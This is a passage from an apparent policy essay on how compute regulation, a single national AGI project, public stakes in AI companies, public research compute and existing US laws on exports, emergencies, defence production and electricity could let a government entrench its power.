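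Somebody also has to update the threshold. An official who can change it every year could set it just below the size of an opponent's cluster.

### How much computing would a narrow rule cover?

Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of the high-end chips produced in 2022 (those made with 7-nanometre or more advanced processes) and roughly 1 in 400,000 of all chips. They also calculate that renting enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $100 million. No consumer, university lab or start-up would spend that much, so a rule with that threshold would reach only large companies.

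Narrow scope can also limit the harm done by enforcement. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* distinguishes this harm from the direct harm of a regulation. The American ban on cocaine, for example, led to no-knock raids and stop-and-frisk searches. Unlike cocaine, a frontier cluster doesn't fit in a pocket, so inspectors could enforce a rule about large clusters without searching anybody's home.

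AI chips are still a tiny share of all chips by number. Deloitte's *2026 global semiconductor industry outlook* estimates that manufacturers will make about 20 million AI chips in 2026, while the industry sold 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds in 2025. That is about 0.002 percent (Deloitte gives 0.2 percent, an arithmetic error). The share is about eight times the 2022 estimate, although the two calculations use different methods.

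But most of those trillion chips are simple parts, with an average price of 74 cents. AI takes a much larger share of advanced production. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's production of 3-to-5-nanometre logic chips in 2025. This isn't directly comparable with the 1 percent for 2022, because Epoch AI measures silicon, not the number of chips, and AI chips are large. An analysis reported by The Decoder puts AI's share of output on TSMC's 3-nanometre lines at just under 60 percent in 2026 and projects 86 percent in 2027. Gartner (2026) expects AI data centres to bring in 36.5 percent of the chip industry's revenue this year and 53 percent by 2030.

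The scope argument therefore holds for privacy, since the rule would cover almost nobody's phone, laptop or car, but it is much weaker when applied to power. An official who controlled AI chips would control a product that makes up more than a third of all chip sales by value. People also depend on these chips without owning them. A voter who uses an unregulated phone to ask a chatbot about a minister's finances still gets the answer from a regulated data centre.

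Narrow rules may also be hard to keep narrow. Algorithms improve about threefold a year, so a regulator who wanted to keep covering equally capable models would have to cut the threshold by two-thirds every year. After five years, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have fallen to about 4 × 10²³. At the prices Sastry and colleagues used, that much compute costs around $400,000, which plenty of start-ups could afford. The regulator could instead let the threshold rise and cover only frontier models. That would keep the rule narrow, but its supporters would have to accept that it stops covering dangerous models once they become cheap to train.

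### The difference between informing and denying

Some oversight only requires a company to report information to the government, while other oversight lets an official stop the company. The Pennsylvania company with 100,000 chips could start work the same day it filed a required report, but it would have to wait for approval if it needed a permit.

A reporting scheme could collect a fair amount of information without anyone reading customers' work. Heim and colleagues point out that cloud operators can already see how many chips a customer uses, what type they are, when they are used, and how much internet traffic goes in and out. A model serving the public needs constant traffic, while a training run usually reads data stored on site. So an operator could often tell a regulator that a customer was training something large without knowing what it was.

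Many proposals mix the two kinds of oversight. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* groups a company's duties under four headings:

- notifying the government before a frontier training run;
- describing its physical security and cybersecurity;
- reporting large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs;
- sharing the results of safety tests.

All of these measures only provide information. But under the same proposal, only developers who submit to oversight would be "authorized to train" potentially risky frontier systems. An official with the power to reject a company's report as inadequate could therefore stop its training run.

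### Do reporting duties turn into permits?

In China, registration rules for AI services effectively grew into a licensing system, which the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, presents as a warning. In 2022 the Chinese government began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms, and in 2023 it extended registration and security reviews to public generative AI services. The institute says officials designed the system as a light requirement for products already released. Regulators later began withholding approval until a model satisfied them on safety and on "core socialist values". This can happen easily in China because no independent court or opposition party can tell the regulators to stop.

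In the United States, the reporting duty in the 2023 executive order never became a permit requirement before Trump revoked the order. That should reassure people who fear that reporting will lead to licensing, but not people who want reports to serve as a check on presidents, since a president can abolish a duty that rests on an executive order.

Statutory reporting duties can last for decades without turning into permits. Since the late 1980s, many American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency every year, and the duty is still only to report. Representative Nanette Barragán's data-centre bill would expand regulation, but towards stricter reporting. It would make voluntary environmental reporting mandatory, according to Broadband Breakfast.

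A handful of cases can't show how often reporting requirements turn into permission requirements, but they suggest that it matters whether the company has to wait for an answer. An official who must accept a registration before a product goes on sale can delay the sale by calling the form incomplete, whereas a report filed after the fact gives the official nothing to withhold. The US bill described by King & Spalding would create a public registry of frontier models and require companies to register before selling them. Unless the final text makes filing alone sufficient, the registry could become a permit system without any change to the law.

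*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* acknowledges that corrupt or oppressive policymakers could also misuse a registry that never changes. This worry is reasonable but easy to overstate. A few companies design the chips and own most of the large data centres, so even without a registry, a determined president could demand their sales records and probably have a decent list within weeks, which a newspaper or an opposition party couldn't do.

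Outsiders would therefore learn more from a public registry than the executive would. A confidential registry would lose most of this advantage. Sastry and colleagues worry about leaks to competitors and foreign rivals. That is a good reason to keep some details secret, but each company's compute total would reveal much less than floor plans or customer lists. Astral Codex Ten describes a public database of basic facts about data centres that train AI, such as the size of their training runs.

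### The executive's own clusters

If Congress created a chip registry, it would very likely exempt military and intelligence clusters. The registry would then cover everyone except the people who command the army, and critics can fairly say those are the people most likely to abuse compute.

The exempt clusters could be very large. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to replace scattered clusters with government-owned AI supercomputers, housed in hardened data centres cleared for secret work. A Pentagon official said the new infrastructure would also support AI across the rest of the federal government. If civilian agencies ran their AI on these machines, an exemption meant for military secrets could also hide their computing from oversight.

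Congress has asked for little information about the Pentagon's AI computing. The defence act for fiscal 2025, as reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle D ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2024), required the Pentagon to expand that computing and draw up a roadmap of what it would need. Unlike the other three sections on AI in that part of the act, the computing section doesn't require a briefing or report to congressional committees. It also doesn't require an inventory of existing chips.

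The following year's act created a Pentagon steering committee on the future of AI. Harper (2025) reports that the deputy defence secretary must send the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by January 31, 2027, including an assessment of the resources AI will require. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this could become a "box-checking exercise", because the committee has no dedicated staff or budget and might meet only three or four times before the deadline. Congress also can't learn from an assessment of future needs what resources the Pentagon already has.

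Civilian agencies disclose more, but not reliably. A 2020 executive order requires US agencies to publish yearly lists of their AI uses. According to *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), the combined list for 2024 has more than 2,000 entries but leaves out classified uses, and independent audits have found substantial underreporting. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026) finds that entries in Canada's similar register often omit how uncertain a system's results are and how much discretion officials keep, partly because departments interpret the central instructions differently. These lists cover uses of AI rather than chips, but a chip registry that relied on agencies' own descriptions would probably have the same problems.

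Several proposals would require governments themselves to report, though they differ on who would receive the reports. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have all organisations with clusters above a threshold declare them to "domestic authorities". Read literally, "all organisations" includes ministries, but in most countries the authority receiving the declarations would probably also be part of the executive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends reporting requirements, some triggered by compute, for a possible US government project to build AI as capable as people.

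Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* is clearer about getting information to people outside the executive. It proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use, automatic alerts to special courts or congressional committees when an AI system behaves suspiciously, and more capacity for Congress's auditors to examine AI in national security. An auditor would learn far more from complete logs than from a chip count, but a chip count would help check that the logs were complete. If a cluster had been running all year and the logs accounted for only half of its work, the auditor would know to ask about the rest.

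The military has a real case for secrecy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspecting AI data centres on military sites risks exposing other secrets, and proposes keeping AI data centres and military sites apart. But legislators can learn the total number of chips without inspecting a base, because an agency could give that number in confidence to a committee already cleared for secrets.

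The committee could also check the number roughly. Suppose chipmakers reported selling 10 million AI chips in the country, and private owners had registered 9 million. The missing million would have to be in government hands, smuggled abroad, scrapped or hidden by a private owner. If the agencies admitted to only 200,000, the other 800,000 would still need an explanation. The committee could also look at electricity use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* puts the power draw of one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, at 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling. The executive would struggle to hide a cluster that size, though it might hide what the cluster was doing.

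So the objection defeats a registry with a blanket military exemption, but not one in which the executive reports its own chips to somebody outside the executive. Such a registry still needs a committee that wants to know how many chips the executive has, which is less likely when the president's party runs the committee. Congress must approve the Pentagon's $29.5 billion, so legislators who want that information could make a yearly count of the chips a condition of the money.

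## The dispute over state ownership and allocation of compute

A committee that counts the Pentagon's chips can assume that most of the country's compute belongs to others. Proposals for state allocation would change that to very different degrees, from merging every leading AI company into a single national project to lending academics a few chips for a year. Of these two, only the merger looks like a way for a government to avoid losing power.

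### The case for a single national project

The best-known early argument is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be in charge of building superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans. He expected the leading companies to "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress to pay for the chips, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. In his account, the government wouldn't have to nationalise anything outright, because the companies could work for the Pentagon roughly as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

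Much of the case for state control concerns espionage. Aschenbrenner doubts that a private company could stop Chinese intelligence from stealing a trained model, and a thief who copied one would get everything the developer had paid for. Protecting it would mean vetting and constantly monitoring researchers, guarding data centres, and getting a lot of help from American intelligence agencies. A later proposal, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), asserts that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already. It also notes that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI as capable as people.

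A merger would also end the race among American companies. Suppose safety tests on a new model give ambiguous results that a three-month delay would resolve. A company that waits may lose its customers to one that doesn't, whereas a single project could wait without falling behind if it were far enough ahead of China. Aschenbrenner thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow for such decisions.

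The argument most relevant to entrenchment is Aschenbrenner's case for putting the government in command of superintelligence. He expects it to be the most powerful weapon in the world, and democracies put elected governments in charge of their weapons. Few people, he argues, would want Elon Musk to command the nuclear arsenal. In his view, courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders keep the government from abusing that arsenal, and giving private companies their own warheads wouldn't help. He adds that those institutions have lasted for centuries, while the special governance arrangements of AI companies failed their first test (presumably a reference to OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days). He also wants Congress involved, perhaps by having the Senate confirm the key officials, because even the vice president didn't know about the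 original Manhattan Project.

Aschenbrenner makes a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to chief executives, whom he fears because AI will have replaced most of their employees. But a president in charge of the project would have the same advantage, and generals can't refuse orders that go straight to machines. Nuclear weapons are also a poor comparison because they are almost useless in domestic politics, whereas AI labour could help a president win an election or audit a newspaper's taxes.

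### What disappears along with the rivals

The fullest reply is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people. One of its main points is that a merger would remove the outsiders best able to detect misconduct in the project. Rival companies employ experts who might recognise a hidden loyalty in a competitor's model, and the companies have a commercial motive to publicise it. After a merger, almost everyone with that knowledge would work for the project. Congress's auditors could hire former staff, but they would know less each month about the newest systems.

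Competition between AI companies also makes it possible to resist the executive. If the executive used AI to search the tax records of thousands of opposition donors, the donors could hire lawyers who used an equally good model from another company. If there were only one AI project, they would have only what it chose to sell. Companies sell their best models partly because they would otherwise lose customers to competitors, and Forethought notes that a sole project would lack this incentive. A president could then have exclusive access to the best models by default, without having to fight for it.

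The president also can't work closely with every AI company at once, but could work very closely with a single project. Forethought expects this to make the project and the government less independent of each other. In the hypothetical country with 100 units of compute, revoking two licences gave the governing bloc a lead of about 4 to 1. A full merger would give it all 100 units.

Supporters can reply that a well-designed project would preserve some competition. The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and it could forbid the project from lobbying, buying advertising or investing in the media. Forethought thinks such rules would help but be less robust than real rivals, because they depend on policy and not on "competitive survival". A monopoly that breaks its own rules faces only criticism, whereas a company with rivals goes out of business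 if it stops selling good AI.

Having several AI companies does not guarantee that a country is protected either. If they all depended on Pentagon contracts, or had all seen what happened to Anthropic, they might all keep quiet. Competition probably protects a country only if at least one company can withstand the consequences of angering the government. Forethought sees a serious risk of a coup even when several companies have similar capabilities.

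### Whether the other benefits justify it

Forethought also doubts that a merger would bring the other benefits its supporters expect. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation can slow separate companies without a merger. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies scrutinise each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

Pooling American chips could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. It would lengthen the American lead, which would allow a longer pause, but China might respond by pooling its own chips, perhaps more efficiently. It would also be politically hard to stop a project at the crucial moment if Congress had funded it to beat China. A merged project would have fewer systems to defend against spies but would be a much more attractive target. The government could instead help secure several companies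 or require them to meet its security standards.

Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. The disagreement is partly about how likely other disasters are. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who put it at 50 percent could accept everything they say about power and still want a single project, if merging projects would make the AI safer.

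Aschenbrenner could answer that none of this matters because the government project will happen anyway. Forethought argues that rising costs suggest fewer projects, but not necessarily only one. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can split the revenue and both make money. Aschenbrenner expected the government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. At the end of 2026, the leading companies were still competing.

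Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* accordingly advises governments to avoid centralisation "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks", and to make any single project they do create as coup-proof as they can. That seems sensible, but a lot depends on who decides that a project is necessary. Most of the evidence about Chinese espionage would be classified and held by the executive, so an executive that wanted a monopoly for its own reasons would have little trouble arguing that one was necessary. Congress could ask for something harder to fake, such as proof that the government had tried to secure several companies separately and failed.

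### Designs in between

One of a few compromises Forethought suggests would limit a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the early stage of building a model that usually takes the most compute. Several private companies would then get access to models nearly as good as the project's best, refine them and sell them to the public. This would spread the use of AI much more widely than a monopoly would, but it wouldn't spread the compute. A president might still order the project to keep running its best model after the companies had received theirs.

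Another rule would require a company that had pulled far ahead to sell its rivals any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. At the growth rates in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a tenfold gap is roughly seven to eleven months of progress, depending on whether improvements made after the main training run are counted. An opposition party that used the rivals' AI would therefore be less than a year behind. That lag might be tolerable in a normal year, but less so if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

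Foreign partners are a third possible check. Aschenbrenner hopes that a coalition of democracies would provide some checks, and cites the Quebec Agreement, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their nuclear work and promised not to use the weapons against anyone without each other's consent. That agreement was a secret between two heads of government, however, which makes it a poor model of accountability. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project shared between governments. Allies might well restrain a president's use of AI abroad, but they would have less reason to interfere if the president used it against domestic opponents. They would have more leverage if some of the data centres were in their countries, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends distributing data centres across democratic countries.

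### Public shares in AI companies

In 2026 American politicians and companies were more interested in shares than in a merger. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the boldest bill in June. It would use a one-time tax to take half the stock of the largest AI companies and put it in a state-owned fund (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). The threshold is $200 million in annual AI sales, according to Fortune (2026). Sanders estimates that a 5 percent yearly dividend from the fund would pay everyone in America more than $1,000.

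A seven-member commission would manage the fund. The president would nominate commissioners from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would use their votes to block company decisions that hurt the American people, a test about as vague as the national interest. Nobody would apply to the commission for compute, so there would be no refusal to appeal. A customer turned away by one of the companies would have to complain to that company.

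With half the votes, the fund could block almost anything, and it would need only one friendly private shareholder to form a majority. The more serious problem is that it would own half of every large AI company. Although the companies would keep separate names and staff, the same seven people would control the largest stake in each and could press all of them to drop the same customer. That recreates part of the danger of a single project without a merger. Sanders wants the fund to have this power, and argues in an op-ed quoted in Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders proposes having government take half of Anthropic and OpenAI* that it would counter "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". The bipartisan list would make the commission harder to capture, though perhaps not for long if a president could dismiss commissioners for how they voted.

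Smaller stakes raise the issue of favouritism rather than control. Moon (2026) reports in Engadget that Altman suggested leading AI companies give 5 percent of their equity to US sovereign funds. A stake that size wouldn't give the government control of a company, and if it held the same stake in every company, it would have no reason to favour one over another. A stake in a single company, however, gives officials a reason to steer contracts and chips towards it. The Trump administration has already taken 10 percent of Intel, according to Fortune (2026).

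Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalisation and outright ownership "hard" nationalisation, and rejects both. A 5 percent stake carries a very different risk of entrenchment from a 50 percent stake. But Thierer's alternative, a broad tax, has the advantage that it could raise money for the public without giving officials shareholder votes. It wouldn't satisfy people who want control. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't hold, an argument similar to Aschenbrenner's about Musk and the nuclear arsenal.

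### Public compute for researchers

The mildest schemes give compute to people who couldn't otherwise afford it. The main American one is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) reports more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners so far. In September 2026 it announced a permanent operations centre, for which the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) will receive $35 million over five years, less than 1/800 of what the Pentagon requested for AI supercomputers.

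*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers apply with a proposal of no more than three pages. At least two reviewers assess whether the work fits the programme's focus areas, the method is feasible, the team is experienced and ready to start, and the project needs as many chips as requested. A committee with a member from every supplier then matches successful proposals to machines, and may reduce the amount of computing granted. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask to be hidden from the private partners. All recipients must publish their results.

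The amounts of compute are small. The federally supported systems on offer in January 2026 had a total of 1,360 H100-class chips, plus some older ones, and NAIRR projects share some of these systems with other users. The Pennsylvania company with 100,000 chips would have more than 70 times as many. Private partners also contribute computing time, but they can stop. Dahan and colleagues list the offerings from Nvidia, Amazon and Google Cloud as "on pause".

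NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets no upper limit on requests and describes no appeal. A refused researcher loses little without an appeal, because the programme accepts proposals at any time and researchers can apply elsewhere, such as to ACCESS. This related NSF programme examines large requests more closely than small ones and excludes reviewers with a conflict of interest. ACCESS publishes its awards but keeps applications and reviews confidential, so outsiders can't see who was refused, which they would need to know to detect refusals motivated by a grudge.

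An administration that wanted to use NAIRR for its own ends could rewrite the focus areas, one of which currently covers AI's security and trustworthiness, and let honest reviewers apply the new list. It probably wouldn't interfere with individual applications.

CalCompute, California's public computing cluster, is still mostly a plan. A 2025 state law gives a consortium of academics, labour representatives and other experts until January 1, 2027 to design it. Officials in the governor's administration choose some of the members, and legislative leaders choose the others. The law leaves open who will judge requests to use the cluster, by what criteria, and whether applicants can appeal.

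India's government has gone further. Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology subsidises the use of chips supplied by private data-centre companies. By late 2025 the programme had more than 38,000 chips, and users paid an average of about 65 rupees, less than a dollar, per chip per hour. The ministry also chooses companies to build Indian AI models. One of these companies, Sarvam AI, received 4,096 H100s for six months, about three times as many chips of that class as NAIRR's federal systems had in total. A rejected start-up can ask a court to review the ministry's decision, as it could with other acts of government, but it may run out of money before the court rules. It can also rent chips at the market price, but it must then compete with a company that pays much less.

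### When allocation becomes dangerous

How much an executive could gain from these schemes depends on the share of the country's compute that the government owns or allocates, whether refused applicants can get compute elsewhere, and how much discretion is given to whoever decides on applications.

| Scheme | Share of national compute | Other suppliers | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single national project | Nearly all the largest clusters | None at the frontier | Very high; project leaders and the president decide |
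| Sanders bill | Half the votes in every large AI company | Small or foreign companies | High; seven commissioners judge the public interest |
| IndiaAI Mission | Large by Indian standards | Yes, but without the subsidy | Fairly high when the ministry picks companies |
| NAIRR | Tiny | Many | Low for single applications, higher for focus areas |
| CalCompute | None yet | Many | Undecided |

The danger comes mostly from combining ownership of most of a country's compute with discretion over who gets it. A minister who can hand out 1,000 chips at will can reward friends but can't cut anyone off from compute. A government that owned every chip in the country but rented them out by lottery couldn't choose who benefited. Companies refused by the compute reserve that Sastry and colleagues describe would have few other suppliers, and only limits on the managers' discretion would protect them.

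Limits on discretion are also the easiest of the three protections to remove. An agency can replace a lottery with a national-interest test almost at once, but a country that has lost its independent suppliers may need years to build new ones. A president could also increase the government's share quickly in an emergency, for instance with priority orders under the Defense Production Act. Allocation rules that look fair therefore seem a poor reason to accept a near-monopoly on compute.

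Fair rules for applicants wouldn't help much with a single national project, because the government would use most of the compute itself. Peer review protects a professor who wants 50 chips without limiting what a president does with a million. At the other end of the table, legislators who want to help universities could expand their compute considerably before the government's share becomes a worry. NAIRR's stock of H100-class chips could grow fiftyfold and still be smaller than the Pennsylvania company's.

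## What the law already lets a US president do to compute

No American statute deals with compute in general, but older laws on exports, emergencies, military supply, electricity and communications all apply to chips or data centres to some extent. Whether a compute law would give a president dangerous new powers, as critics say, depends on how many of those powers a president already has. The existing laws differ in what must happen before officials can act, who makes the decision, and whether a court can block it.

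### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president restrict exports of "dual-use" goods (civilian goods with military uses) for reasons of national security or foreign policy, without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods need a licence and who gets one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, the act gives the president broad authority and, unlike earlier export statutes, has no expiry date, so Congress doesn't have to vote to renew it.

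Companies have unusually few ways to fight export-control decisions. Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule, consider public comments, and be able to show a judge that the result isn't arbitrary. The U.S. Code exempts nearly all export-control decisions from these requirements. The president must give two congressional committees advance notice of changes to the regulations, but the committees can't veto them. A company can still argue in court that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but not simply that their decision was unreasonable. The exemption is old. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) described decisions under the previous export law as "nearly impossible to challenge effectively in court" until shortly before that report.

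Export law also applies inside the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *§ 734.13 Export*, a company exports technology or source code when it releases them to a foreign person on American soil. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guide from a national physics laboratory, explains that this "deemed export" counts as going to the person's country of citizenship. So if an Indian engineer in Pennsylvania reads a chip's controlled specifications, the engineer's employer has exported them to India. Permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.

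Lawyers disagree about whether a company "exports" an AI model by letting a foreigner use it, since a chatbot user sees the model's answers but not its code or trained weights. In June 2026 Commerce ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority for the order plausible. An essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that the deemed-export theory doesn't fit, partly because BIS has said that potential access isn't a release. If Rozenshtein is right, a power worded to cover only foreigners could cut off all of a model's users, because a company that can't reliably tell which of them are foreign may have to block everyone.

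The order to Anthropic was an "is-informed" letter, a notice from officials that one company needs a licence for something its competitors may still do freely. Just Security explains that Commerce can send such letters privately when it finds that an activity may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The letters can impose new licence requirements, as they apparently did for Nvidia and AMD in April 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. They can also cancel licences that companies already hold, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports, With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025) reported a month later.

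These letters are probably the part of export law most open to political abuse, because an official can single out a company with little publicity and little risk of being overruled. The official must still cite a foreign danger. A letter forbidding a company to rent AI to the opposition's campaign would have nothing to do with exports, and a judge would probably rule that way. But the official could do the company just as much damage by forbidding it to give foreigners access to its best model, and that order would at least look like export control.

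Officials have also used export law to ration compute between countries. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped the computing power that many countries could import. As Mayer Brown (2025) explains, BIS would have approved applications by default until a country reached its cap, and then refused the rest. Commerce wrote the rule without any new statute. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule.

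### A compute licence already in force

In November 2026 Commerce formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and introduced something close to a cluster licence for data centres abroad. Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips had been legally renting them in other countries. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a 2009 BIS opinion that export controls didn't cover cloud computing. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would close the gap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. Commerce later narrowed the gap by regulation.

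The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to anyone who exports advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre, or transfers them between foreign owners. They need a licence if they know the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to a company headquartered, or with a parent headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

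Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. If the Pennsylvania company's 100,000 chips are H100s, that is less than 1 percent of them. BIS adds linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips may need a licence too.

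The threshold is a published number, but officials have discretion over much of the rest:

- They review applications case by case, so no test guarantees approval.
- Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now generally need a licence whoever the customers are, and the commerce secretary can add countries to that list.
- Data centres already serving Chinese customers above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days or "face future export restrictions", which leaves the penalty open.
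- "Commercial recommender systems", such as those of online shops, are exempt, so an official may have to decide whether a cluster that runs both a shop's recommendations and its chatbot qualifies.

Companies were already used to this kind of uncertainty. Holland & Knight (2026) describes guidance from earlier in the year that spared "bona fide operators" of data centres "until further notice" without defining the term. BIS can also reverse its own policy quickly. In January 2026 it stopped presuming that it would refuse exports of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began reviewing them case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

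The Commerce Department also does little to insulate these decisions from the president. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, describes the November rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is part of the president's office. The rule took effect on November 19, two months before the deadline for public comments.

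The rule doesn't require a licence for the Pennsylvania company to buy chips and use them in Pennsylvania, because that isn't an export, and the "in-country" transfers it covers are those within a foreign country. American companies are also exempt from the new requirement for the five countries if the exporter files certain reports. So the rule gives a president little power over domestic rivals, apart from companies that want to serve Chinese customers from data centres abroad. But it shows that the government can define a cluster, count its chips and license it, and Congress could copy much of the rule into a domestic law.

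### Chip-location bills

The Chip Security Act, the main bill on tracking exported chips, is still before Congress. It would probably add little to the executive's power, since Commerce can already attach conditions to an export licence, including reports on where the chips are. The bill would mainly make officials require location checks that are now optional. The Remote Access Security Act is about who may rent chips, so it wouldn't require these checks.

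### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the legal basis for most American sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest. The Treasury usually carries out these orders, and it can freeze a bank account or a building the same day.

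Many data centres have foreign investors, lenders or tenants, so "any interest" could cover a cluster most people would call American. In January 2021 Trump used IEEPA to order rules that would make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. But a president who freezes a cluster can't then use it, because IEEPA allows confiscation only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners involved in them. IEEPA also exempts "informational materials" such as films and publications, which helped persuade federal judges to stop Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. An AI company would probably argue that a chatbot's answers qualify too.

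Congress can end an emergency by passing a resolution, but the president can veto it, so opponents usually need two-thirds of both chambers. Judges rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they are more willing to examine what the statute allows. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" imports under IEEPA doesn't include the power to impose tariffs.

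That ruling will make it harder for a president to find new powers in the act's general language. It wouldn't help a company whose cluster the Treasury had frozen, because the act explicitly allows blocking property. Importers had also paid the tariffs for about a year before they won. They could hope for refunds, but an opposition party cut off from its AI supplier for that long might lose an election before the courts ruled.

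### Priority orders and allocation

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the closest thing the United States has to a law on government allocation of compute. It lets the president require a company to accept certain contracts and fulfil them before any others. It also lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. Neither power requires a war or declared emergency, and Congress has widened the definition of "national defense" to include energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure. The president has delegated most of this authority to federal departments, and the Pentagon can put priority ratings on its own orders.

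Suppose the Pentagon sends the Pennsylvania company a priority order for 60,000 of its 100,000 chips for six months. If the company normally rents out chips on those terms, it must generally accept the order and fill it before those of other customers. The act protects the company from lawsuits by customers it can't serve as a result. If the opposition's campaign is one of those customers, it loses its AI supplier even though no official has mentioned the campaign.

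The government must still pay the company's usual price, and the company can refuse an order for something it doesn't supply. That exception would matter if officials demanded a model without its normal limits, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Anthropic. A company can also sue, but the act lets the president decide what is "necessary or appropriate", so a judge would have few grounds to overrule the decision.

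Allocation goes further than priority orders, and presidents rarely use it. Before controlling how a material is distributed across the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without significantly disrupting normal supplies. AI chips might well meet that test during a shortage. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power to keep scarce masks and gloves in the country.

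The Defense Production Act also helps officials find out who has compute. The 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to make companies report large computing clusters and large training runs. Some critics doubted that the act authorized this. If it does, a president can create a partial chip registry without asking Congress, and can keep it confidential.

Most of the act is temporary, and a president can issue priority orders only while an extension is in force. One renewal ran until September 30, 2025. Trump was relying on the act again in April 2026, when he issued two determinations on electricity and energy infrastructure, according to *The Political Constraint on America's Data-Center Power Buildout* (Sofi, 2026). In October, *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) still described it as a general-purpose tool that presidents of both parties use to subsidise favoured industries.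 Unlike with export law, a hostile Congress can remove these powers by not extending them.

### Electricity and communications

Officials could also target a cluster through its electricity supply. The Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order temporary connections and deliveries of electricity during a war, or when the secretary finds an emergency such as a shortage or a sudden rise in demand. The secretary can act without notice or a hearing. A company that objects must ask the department to reconsider before going to a federal appeals court. Orders that conflict with environmental law last no more than 90 days, but the secretary can renew them.

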